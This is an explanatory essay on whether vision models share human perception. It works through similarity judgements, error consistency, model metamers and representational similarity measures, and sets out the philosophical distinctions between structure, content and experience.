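# Does an AI system perceive what we perceive? Structural similarity and the content of machine representations

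## What it would mean for a machine to see what we see

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and produces information about it, usually a label, a description or an answer to a question. Most current vision models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple units that each hold a number. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections over many examples. Such models can sort photographs of everyday objects much as people do, and objects that people judge to be alike sometimes produce similar numbers inside the model. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what this match shows. It may show that the model perceives the objects that people perceive, or only that the model and people arrange the same pictures in the same way.

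A person looks at a white cup on a wooden table and, when asked what is there, answers "a cup". A vision model receives a photograph taken from the same viewpoint and outputs "cup". Someone who says the model sees the same thing as the person could mean any of four things.

The remark could mean that the person and the model give the *same responses* to the same inputs, "cup" for the cup and "bowl" for a bowl. It could mean that their internal states have the *same structure*, with the states in one system related to each other as the states in the other are. If the person's state on seeing the cup is closer to her state on seeing a bowl than to her state on seeing a lamp, the same holds in the model. It could mean that their states have the *same content*, so that both are about a cup and both would be mistaken if no cup were there. Or it could mean that their states have the *same phenomenal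 character*, so that there is something it is like for the model to see the cup, and it is the same as what it is like for the person. None of these claims follows from the one before it.

### Responses and structure

Structure is the pattern of relations among a set of items, apart from what the items are. Comparing the structure of internal states requires a way to measure how far apart two states are. Suppose a layer of a network has just two units. Any image produces one number on each unit, so it corresponds to a point on a sheet of graph paper, with one unit's number on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the photograph of the cup gives (1, 1), a photograph of a bowl (4, 1) and a photograph of a lamp (1, 5), then the distance from cup to bowl is 3, from cup to lamp 4, and from bowl to lamp √(3² + 4²) = 5. The sheet is the layer's activation space, in which each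 possible pattern of activity in the layer is one point. A real layer may have thousands of units, and its activation space has one dimension for each unit, but distance works in the same way.

Suppose another network puts the cup at (7, 2), the bowl at (7, 5) and the lamp at (3, 2). Every coordinate has changed, but the three distances are still 3, 4 and 5. Pairing cup with cup, bowl with bowl and lamp with lamp therefore preserves the relations between the objects. A pairing that does this is called a structural match. We can also compare a network with a person, using distances derived from her ratings of how alike the objects are or from recordings of her brain. Representational similarity analysis compares two such tables of distances by correlating them.

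Agreement in responses does not guarantee a structural match, because a label depends only on the region of activation space into which a point falls. In the toy layer, a rule that outputs "lamp" whenever the upright number exceeds 3 gives the same answer whether the lamp is at (1, 5) or (1, 50). There is some reason to think that real models, too, can agree with us without matching our structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that vision models rely more on texture, relative to shape, than people do, and that they differ from one another in overall geometry. A model that identifies an object by its glaze and a person who identifies it by its outline will agree on every photograph in which that glaze and outline occur together.

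Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while the data stay encrypted, is an extreme case. Each step yields a new encrypted pattern that decrypts to the correct result of that step. *Representation biases* (2025) uses it to show how little the surface form of the patterns may reveal about the computation they carry out. A vision model run under such encryption could label the cup correctly while its internal patterns looked nothing like the unencrypted ones. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows that such a mismatch is possible but provides little evidence about ordinary networks. Closer to practice, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that a network may contain several different mechanisms for the same function where one would ideally do.

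If the responses include judgements of similarity, as they do in many experiments on people, agreement in responses is already agreement in one kind of structure. The states that produced the judgements may still differ in structure.

### Structure and content

When a person sees the cup, the resulting activity in her brain is not itself a cup. Philosophers call the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, the vehicle. The content is what that state represents, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. In the toy layer, the point (1, 1) is a candidate vehicle, and its content, if it has any, might be the cup. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers who study the insides of networks use the word "feature" for both, sometimes for a direction in activation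 space and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve. "This network has a cup feature" can therefore mean that the network has a certain direction in its activation space or that it represents cups, and these two claims need different evidence.

*How to Think about Mental Content*, by Egan, describes an adding machine whose physical states can be paired with numbers so that, after entering the states paired with any two numbers, it enters the state paired with their sum. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. If one pairing assigns 3, 4 and 7 to three of the states, a pairing that doubles every number assigns them 6, 8 and 14, and the device still adds correctly. Egan notes that such mappings are easy to find, and most theorists want a more robust relation between a state and what it is about. A match for the triangle of distances is just as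 easy to find. Three villages 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart have the same structure as the cup, the bowl and the lamp, but nobody supposes that the network represents the villages.

On the usual view, a state that has content can be wrong. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age. If a tree grows two rings in one year, whoever counts them gets the age wrong, but the rings themselves are not mistaken. A belief can be mistaken, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, says this capacity also matters to science because misrepresentation explains failure. For example, if the cells that track a rat's position misrepresent where it is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and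 does not reach the food.

If somebody replaces the cup on the table with a candle moulded and painted to look exactly like it, the person still answers "a cup" and the model still outputs "cup". The person is mistaken, because her state represents a cup and there is none. The model is mistaken too if its state represents a cup, but it is correct if its state represents a cup-shaped object, since the candle is one. So one system may be in error while the other is not, even though their responses agree and the distances may agree too.

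Engineers would score the output as wrong by comparing it with labels that people wrote. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets the stricter condition that the failure must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer who notices the mismatch. It is far from obvious that an image classifier meets that condition.

Even a perfect internal match might not settle what a system represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that two beings who are physical replicas from the skin inwards can have mental states that refer to different things, because reference depends partly on their surroundings or history. The best-known source of this view is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical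 composition. Pitt (2020) points out in *Notes to Mental Representation* that Putnam's own argument concerned the meanings of words, and that other philosophers have interpreted it as applying to thoughts. If they are right, even a complete structural match is not enough for two systems to have the same content.

Representations can also have the same content when they lead to different responses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a traveller using a map of Toronto with its compass rose aligned the wrong way round. She reliably goes wrong, but her map is still a map of Toronto.

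Noam Chomsky rejects the whole inquiry into content. In a passage that Egan discusses, he denies that there is any meaningful question about the content of a person's internal representations when they see a cube in an experiment. On his view, describing a structure as "representing an edge" is only a convenient way to sort structures by their role in processing. If he is right, we could compare the person's and the model's responses to the cup and their internal structures, but there would be no further fact about content in either. Egan objects that too many things would then count as representations, since an intelligent system has all sorts of intermediate states. The objection has force, but the claim that the person and the model share the same content still assumes that there are facts about content, which not every theorist grants.

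### Content and experience

Even if the model's state represents a cup, by whatever standard one prefers, the model may or may not experience the cup. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject, if there is one, such as how the white glaze looks against the wood, as opposed to the information that the glaze is white.

People represent many things without being conscious of them. Shea's example is walking along a street, where the mind tracks the direction of the path and the movements of other people, and constantly adjusts the walker's gait. For Yetman, the typical representation in cognitive science is something like a subconscious cognitive map rather than a conscious perception. So a model might represent the cup just as the person does and experience nothing. But it is disputable whether representation can be separated from experience in this way. Shea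 sets consciousness aside in his own theory, but allows that perhaps only conscious experience can properly explain how representations can be about things. If so, a model without experience would fall short on content too.

People use "perceive" for more than one of these claims. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing how close AI systems come to general intelligence, defines object recognition as the ability to identify and categorise objects in a visual scene. By that definition, which does not mention consciousness, a model that labels cups well enough recognises them. Someone who reserves "perceive" for conscious seeing will deny that the model perceives anything, even if they accept all its test results. Perceiving also differs from representing, since a person with her eyes shut can represent the cup she left in the kitchen. The claims that a model perceives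 a cup, represents it and is conscious of it therefore each need their own support.

### Empirical and conceptual questions

An empirical question is one that observation could settle. For example, one could find out whether the model would still output "cup" without the handle by editing the photograph and running the model. A conceptual question would remain even if everyone agreed on all the observations, and the candle raises one. Suppose two researchers agree on every output the model would produce, every activation inside it and the effect of every change they could make to it. One holds that the state represents cups, so the model got the candle wrong, while the other holds that it represents cup-shaped things, so the model got the candle right. They disagree about what it takes for a state to represent one thing rather than another, and testing the model on another photograph would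 not settle that.

Psychologists have disputes of this form about people. Some hold that infants represent what other people believe, while others hold that infants only keep track of how other people behave. Shea observes that such disputes often persist even when both sides agree on what the organism is sensitive to and how it behaves, but he thinks a good theory of content would help settle them.

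Some disputes look conceptual only because nobody has run the right experiment. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary study of how the brain represents the ripeness of an apple. If the experimenters use a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones tend not to be, they may mistake a neural response to colour for a response to ripeness. They could distinguish the two by using a variety that can be green when ripe. Similarly, photographs of unglazed cups and glazed bowls would show whether a model's "cup" state depends on the glaze or the shape.

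The two kinds of question often arise about the same result. Suppose researchers can read the presence of a cup off a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that information researchers can read off a state may play no part in producing behaviour. It is an empirical question whether the model uses the information. There is also the conceptual question of whether a state must be used in order to represent anything, and the answer determines how much the finding shows. The standard is unsettled even for brains. Pohl and colleagues cite work by Favela and Machery in which neuroscientists reported high uncertainty about what counts as evidence for representation.

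Researchers mostly measure the responses and structure of vision models, by counting matching labels, collecting similarity judgements and comparing distances between activations, but the conclusions people draw are often about content or experience. The title of *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), a paper on models that work with both images and text, makes a claim about structure, but a reader can easily conclude from it that the models see as people see. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, criticise a similar inference in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that AI models develop increasingly similar internal geometries because they all approximate one underlying reality. The measurements behind it compare how similar pairs of inputs are in one model with how similar the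 same pairs are in another. Landau and Keren argue that such a comparison cannot explain why a state has one content rather than another. Even if a person and a model agreed on every such comparison for the cup, the bowl and the lamp, it would take a further argument to show that the model's state is about a cup, and another to show that the model experiences one.

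## Evidence from behaviour: similarity judgements, errors and matched images

A person and a model can both answer "cup" for different reasons, so researchers compare them on behaviour that reveals more than a label. They test whether people and models judge the same objects to be alike. They make pictures harder to recognise and check whether people and models fail on the same ones. They also construct pictures that a network cannot distinguish from a photograph of a cup, and ask people what those pictures show.

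### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant looks at photographs of three objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the first two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk has more in common with wine. The largest collection of such choices is in the THINGS database. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it holds 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. It covers less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

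Researchers summarise the choices with a statistical model. It gives every object a score of zero or more on a few dozen dimensions, and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "kitchen-related" and "white", and the scores are (3, 1) for the cup, (2, 1) for the bowl and (1, 3) for the lamp. The model calculates how similar two objects are by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding the results. Cup and bowl get 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, cup and lamp get 6, and bowl and lamp get 5. Cup and bowl are the most similar pair, so the lamp is the odd one out. The model turns the three numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, which gives the lamp a 67 per cent chance of being picked as the odd one out. The fitted dimensions have no names, so people name them afterwards by looking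 at the objects with the highest scores on each.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to two models that are now several generations old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the images, while GPT-3.5, which could not take images, received written descriptions. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people, so the equal number is not a finding. They then tested how well the dimensions predicted held-out choices and sorted 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories, such as animals and food.

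| System | Input | Own held-back choices predicted | Ceiling for that prediction | Objects sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | descriptions | 56.7% | 65.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | images | 63.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| People | images | 64.1% | 67.2% | 87.1% |

Guessing would correctly predict a third of the choices and correctly sort about a tenth of the objects. The ceiling is below 100 per cent because the same triplet does not always get the same answer. The prediction figures measure how well each set of dimensions predicts the choices of the system it came from, and so how orderly those choices are. They do not measure agreement with people.

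Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, while the models had narrower categories such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues caution that lacking a dimension does not show that a person or model cannot perceive something, since people may count vegetables under food. The same caution should apply to the models' missing colour dimensions.

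GPT-3.5 makes it hard to infer sight from similarity judgements. It never received a picture, yet its choices fell into much the same categories as ours, and language models also reproduce many human judgements of colour. A system can evidently learn from text which objects people group together. Models trained only on text do seem to capture sensory features less well, as one would expect. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations taken from language models predicted people's THINGS choices less well than the ceiling of about 68 per cent, and they diverged from people on visually grounded dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models fell short on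 sensorimotor features.

A model that takes images can still arrive at our choices in a different way. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the THINGS choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The network cannot answer questions, so they inferred its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer, treating the two images with the most similar activations as the pair and the remaining image as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices they recovered 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The similarities between objects for the network correlated moderately with those for people, at 0.55.

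Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly about what things are, such as "food-related", or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are, while a larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency. Even dimensions that seemed to correspond did not match exactly. The network's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension gave some animals very low scores and gave cages and wire mesh high ones, presumably because these often appear in photographs of animals.

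Mahner and colleagues also removed the dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same object although their choices depended on markedly different dimensions. A person might reject the lamp because the cup and the bowl are both tableware, while the network rejects it because both are round and shiny. Models can differ from people in opposite directions and still make many of the same choices. The language models in the study by Du and colleagues had fewer dimensions for colour and shape than people, while VGG-16 relied more on visual properties than people do.

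Everyday objects may also make agreement between models and people too easy, because everyone has words for them. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* used photographs of 360 rocks, which most people cannot name. Models including GPT-4o rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar rocks close together, and rotated it to match a space derived from human ratings as closely as possible. GPT-4o's positions correlated with the human ones at about 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but at only 0.32 for the dimension running from red to green. With ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue, spread over more dimensions.

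They also used these spaces to predict people's answers in a separate experiment, in which participants had learned to classify 120 of the rocks into ten geological categories. A standard psychological model assumes that people assign a rock to the category whose remembered examples it most resembles. This model accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers when it used distances from GPT-4o's space, and 83.5 per cent when it used distances from human ratings. But the human space was noisy because most pairs had only one or two ratings, and the gap shrank to less than one percentage point when the researchers added five more rated dimensions to the model. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4o's space matches human perception better than people's own ratings do.

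This is the best evidence here for a match in specific visual respects rather than general categories. The model rated rocks on their appearance, and the dimensions that emerged are ones a geologist would recognise. But the paper notes that models may take shortcuts, and that matching dimensions do not show that models use the same visual features as people. For example, a model could estimate grain size from the statistics of fine texture without picking out any grains. The result also covers only rocks, and agreement can be much weaker in other domains. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* compared GPT-4o with 18 people on 1,193 triplets, using 32 computer-made stimuli that had the same shape but different materials. The model and the people agreed on 47 per cent of the triplets, where chance would give 33 per cent. How weak this agreement is depends on how often the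 18 people would agree with one another.

### Matches that researchers train in

Some models resemble people in their similarity judgements because researchers trained them to. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a "teacher" network to imitate human judgements, then adjusted other vision networks so that their internal structure followed the teacher's. The adjusted networks matched people more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements that ran from fine distinctions to broad ones. They also generalised better on standard machine-learning tests. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the 66 human dimensions to align models that handle both images and text.

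This work may well make models more useful, but the resulting match is weaker evidence that a model shares anything with our perception. A match supports a shared basis only to the extent that we would not expect the match without one. We would expect a network trained to match millions of human choices to reproduce such choices whether or not it had anything in common with us beforehand. A large enough table of numbers fitted to the same choices would also reproduce them.

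Some trained matches are stronger evidence than that. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear transformation of their activations, which can stretch, rotate and combine the existing dimensions. The transformation improved agreement with people on THINGS images it had not been trained on, and on two other datasets whose participants had arranged objects by similarity instead of picking the odd one out. A linear transformation cannot add information that the activations lack, so the networks must already have encoded much of what the human choices depend on, but weighted it differently. However, people's choices determined the new weighting, so it is not evidence of any tendency in the networks themselves.

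A network trained to match human similarity judgements can still fail to reproduce how those judgements change with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used data from people who had chosen the odd one out of three pictures while seeing a fourth as context. When the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, and the context is a deer, people reject the canoe and keep the two pictures with animals. A model that ignored the context rejected the dog and kept the two pictures with vehicles. Letting the context change how similarity was computed raised accuracy by up to 15 per cent, and it also helped networks already adjusted to human judgements. Their earlier training had given each picture a fixed representation, whereas people compare the same pictures differently in different contexts.

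These matches are unprompted only to a degree. Nobody trained GPT-4o on ratings of these rocks for the experiment, but it had learned from vast amounts of text and images that people produced, much of which records what people find alike. VGG-16 learned from photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. The match in these models is better evidence than one fitted to the judgements being tested, but weaker than independent convergence by a system that had learned from the world without human input.

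### Making the same mistakes

A person and a model that both name 80 per cent of a set of pictures correctly may fail on the same pictures or on quite different ones. Mistakes are informative because they depend on how the system interpreted the picture, whereas the obvious explanation for a correct answer is that the object was there. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency, which measures how often two systems are both right or both wrong and corrects for how often that would happen by chance.

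Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 blurred photographs and each get 80 right. If their successes were unrelated, one would expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the photographs and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. They would then agree on 68 per cent by chance alone. Now suppose that both were in fact right on 70 photographs and both wrong on 10, so that they agreed on 80. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

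(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

If they had failed on exactly the same 20 photographs, the value would be 1. With only four shared errors it would be 0, and with none it would be −0.25. Accuracy is 80 per cent in all three cases, so equal accuracy is very weak evidence that two systems process pictures alike.

The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If the person calls a blurred cup a bowl and the model calls it an elephant, they count as agreeing, since both were wrong. A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often they gave the same wrong answer on the pictures that both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

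Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both measures to 31 models and to people who had classified distorted pictures into 16 categories in a laboratory. The 14 kinds of distortion included blurring, added noise and reduced contrast. Amounts of blur and noise are not directly comparable, so the researchers ranked each condition by how much it lowered people's accuracy relative to undistorted pictures. They excluded conditions in which people did no better than chance, because comparing two systems that are both guessing is uninformative.

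People's errors agreed with other people's errors more than with those of almost any model. Most models were more accurate than people on undistorted or lightly distorted pictures, so poor accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, often matched or beat older convolutional networks in accuracy, but their errors were the least human-like under moderate distortion. Under severe distortion, transformers' errors were closer to people's than those of convolutional networks, which agreed with people's hardly more than chance under blur or noise. Models trained on images together with text were the most human-like overall. Under moderate distortion, the wrong answers that several models gave were close to those people gave.

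The researchers conclude that the visual features people rely on overlap more with other people's than with the models'. That is a reasonable reading, but positive error consistency alone does not show overlapping features. If blurring has removed nearly everything that distinguishes a cup from a bowl, any system that works from the picture will tend to fail on it, whatever features it uses. The comparison with agreement between people helps because people and models are given the same pictures, so the pictures alone cannot explain why two people agree more than a person and a model do. Xu, Dickens and colleagues also suggest that convolutional networks may rely on texture where people rely on outline and still agree with them under moderate distortion, as long as the distortion leaves both texture and outline partly intact.

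Only four people took part in each condition, and the models tested include none of the large chat assistants that now describe photographs, so the gap may be smaller today. Different errors also don't necessarily mean different content. A short-sighted person looking at cups without her glasses makes different errors from a friend with perfect sight, but her visual states are still about cups.

### Different images, same activations

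Two lights with different physical compositions can look exactly the same colour to a person. Such lights, which colour scientists call metamers, reveal what information our vision discards. Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the equivalent in artificial networks.

The researchers recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image. They then started with an image of random noise and gradually changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. In the toy layer that put the cup at (1, 1), this would mean searching for a different image that lands on the same point. The network's later processing depends only on those activations, so if the match is exact, the network must give both images the same label. The researchers then asked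 people to classify the synthesised images.

A model metamer is an image or sound synthesised to match the activations that a natural one produces at a chosen stage of a network. When that stage was late in the network, people often could not recognise the metamer at all. This happened with both images and sounds, and with networks trained with or without labels. Changes to the networks and their training made the metamers more recognisable but did not eliminate the difference between networks and people. Networks that did well on standard comparisons with brain recordings did not reliably produce metamers that people could recognise.

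The experiment reveals a difference that tests on ordinary photographs miss. The network and a person both label a photograph "cup", but the images that the network treats as equivalent to that photograph, called metamers, include some that look like noise to us. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers that people failed on. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences between images in its own way, beyond what naming objects requires. If all the networks shared one non-human way of seeing, they should have recognised each other's metamers.

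The metamers show that a photograph of a cup is only one of the things that can produce a given pattern of late activations in a network. They are nothing like the images the networks were trained on, but this objection has less force here than it would if the question were whether a network is reliable in practice, because the question is what its late activations respond to. A better reason for caution is that nobody can run the same search on a human brain. People might also have private metamers, images that one person takes for a cup and another for noise, though the wide agreement between people on ordinary pictures gives little reason to expect many.

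Synthesised images have also revealed a previously unnoticed sensitivity that people share with some networks. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) took networks trained to resist small misleading changes to their input and used them to design slight alterations to photographs. These alterations changed which object people reported seeing, and could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. Alterations designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people. So the mismatch that metamers expose varies with training, although no change that Feather and colleagues tried removed it altogether, and some networks predict surprising facts about human vision.

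A metamer, like the cup-shaped candle, does not determine what the network's state represents. The experiment shows that both images produce the same state, but not whether that state represents a cup or whatever the two images have in common.

### Whether a shared basis explains the agreement

Someone could reply that this standard is too high, since none of us has inspected another person's perceptual states. We believe that other people see cups because they agree with us about cups in many new situations, and the simplest explanation is that they detect the same things we do. If a model's responses agree with ours as widely on pictures new to both, the same explanation should apply.

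The principle seems right, and it supports a modest conclusion. GPT-4o placed 360 rocks in nearly the same order of lightness as people do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if it were not responding to lightness, or to something correlated with lightness in those photographs. The animal and food dimensions also recur too consistently across studies to be accidents of a particular test set.

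But the agreement is not yet as wide as the reply assumes. It was much lower for unfamiliar materials than the results for rocks would suggest, and under heavy distortion some networks' errors were almost unrelated to ours. The University of Auckland's press release *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (February 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects in clinical vision tests but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. We would expect a person who can recognise a bicycle to be able to say which of two lines is longer. Models improve quickly, and the next generation may pass these tests, but for now the failures suggest that recognition in these systems does not depend on all the abilities that accompany it in people.

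The agreement that does exist may also have other explanations. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations learned from text, images and brain recordings share a good deal of structure, and they count the odd-one-out results of Du and colleagues among the evidence. But they point out that all the data come from people living in human surroundings on Earth, so the shared structure may reflect those conditions rather than anything every system would have to find. On this account, GPT-3.5 groups a cup with a bowl because people write about them in the same contexts, which they do partly because they see and use them together. The model and the person then agree because their groupings have a common source, and the model need not have perceived anything to reach its grouping.

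This explanation does not compete with the reply in the human case, because we know much more about other people than that their judgements agree with ours. They have eyes and brains like ours, and they learned what cups are by handling them. One could look for comparable evidence about a model, and a test could partly separate the two explanations. If the agreement comes mainly from human descriptions, it should weaken for visual properties that people rarely put into words, as it did for the materials. If it comes from the images themselves, it should still hold for a network trained on images without captions or labels.

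Suppose a future model passes all such tests, agreeing with people on all 1.06 billion THINGS triplets and on as many new pictures as anyone cares to make. It would then be unreasonable to deny that the model is sensitive to the same visible properties as we are. But the tests would not settle which of those properties its states represent, because in any finite set of pictures, several properties belong to exactly the same items. New pictures can separate many of these properties, but they cannot separate being a cup from merely looking like one, since photographs of the cup and the candle can be identical pixel for pixel. The same pictures could not settle which of these properties a person's states represent either.

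## Evidence from internal geometry: comparing distances between activations

Researchers compare the internal states that lead to behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. They ask whether objects that produce similar patterns of activity in one system also produce similar patterns in the other. They cannot compare the systems unit by unit. A network layer may have 4,096 units, while a brain scan measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, and nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which block.

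### How the measures work

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers present the same stimuli to two systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces. For each system, they calculate how much the patterns differ between every pair of stimuli, which gives a table of dissimilarities. Then they correlate the two tables.

Suppose a network layer has four units. A cup produces the activations (1, 2, 3, 4), a bowl (1, 2, 4, 3), a lamp (1, 4, 2, 3) and a dog (4, 3, 2, 1). A common measure of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between two patterns. It is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together from unit to unit, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite. The cup and bowl patterns have a correlation of 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. The table below lists the dissimilarities for all six pairs, alongside invented values for a person's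 brain.

| Pair | Network | Rank | Brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup and bowl | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| cup and lamp | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| bowl and lamp | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| lamp and dog | 1.4 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| bowl and dog | 1.8 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| cup and dog | 2.0 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks instead of the values, so it doesn't matter if one system's dissimilarities are larger overall. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. Spearman's formula for six pairs gives 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77. A value of 1 would mean both systems order the pairs identically. Real studies use far more stimuli. The 1,854 objects in THINGS, for example, form about 1.7 million pairs.

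Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables over the same stimuli, but the tables contain similarities, and their size affects the score. The simplest form subtracts each unit's average over all the stimuli, then computes each table entry by multiplying two patterns unit by unit and adding the products. Two strong and similar patterns give a large positive entry. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, scaled so that its maximum is 1. A few stimuli that produce unusually strong activity can therefore dominate the score, whereas they would have no special weight in the rank correlation above.

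Nearest-neighbour measures use much less of the table. They involve listing the few stimuli most similar to each stimulus in each system, then counting how many the two lists share. Suppose each list has one entry. The cup and the bowl are each other's nearest neighbours in both the network and the brain. The lamp's nearest neighbour is the cup in the network and the dog's is the lamp, but in the brain both are nearest to the bowl. The lists match for two of the four stimuli, so the score is 0.5, where guessing would give a third. Moving the dog ten times further from everything else would leave the score unchanged as long as its nearest neighbour stayed the same.

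### Whether equal distances mean equal content

The hope that such comparisons could reveal content predates RSA. In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that what a brain state represents depends on its position in activation space. On this view, two people have similar concepts of a dog if those concepts occupy similar positions in their activation spaces. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that this comparison requires the two spaces to have the same dimensions. People differ in how many neurons they have and how these are connected, so one person's axes have no obvious counterparts in another's. Matching the axes by what they mean would presuppose the sameness of content that the proposal was supposed to explain.

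Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that comparing two networks' activation spaces does not require matching their axes. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. They calculated the distances between all the activation patterns in each network, then correlated the two sets of distances. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces does not change the correlation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) grew out of this method.

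Laakso and Cottrell tried this comparison on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in one of four formats, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the senses of different species. Three formats encoded the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity across several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list. For each format they trained five networks, each with three units in the middle layer and different random starting connections. Distances between activations in the middle layer correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same format, and above 0.8 between networks with different formats for the light. Correlations with the networks that received list numbers were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, networks with different numbers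 of middle units also developed similar representations.

So one can compare networks that share no axes, which answers part of the objection. It is less clear whether the networks represented the same things. All of them had learned the same five labels, and a network that has to separate reds from yellows will tend to group the reds together whatever its inputs are. The networks that received list numbers had no information about light, but could learn the task because the list was in order of colour. To the extent that their distances agreed with those of the other networks, Laakso and Cottrell's criterion implies that a state driven by a position in a list represents the same colour as a state driven by wavelengths.

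Churchland nevertheless welcomed the method as a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Laakso and Cottrell had compared positions in neural spaces, and a further argument would be needed to show that states with matching neural positions have matching contents. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives the example of two people's representations of a dog. One person places the dog low on size and in the middle on speed, and the other places it low on usefulness and in the middle on furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it as having different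 properties.

Fodor and Lepore also raise the problem of collateral information. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and your friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that hers lacks, but normally you would both still be thinking of Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to decide how many such differences two concepts can have and still count as similar. The same problem arises for vision models. If a model's training photographs mostly showed cups next to sinks, its internal states for cups and sinks may be closer together than a person's are. We could say that the model represents cups and associates them with sinks, or that it represents something slightly different from cups, and the distances would be the same either way.

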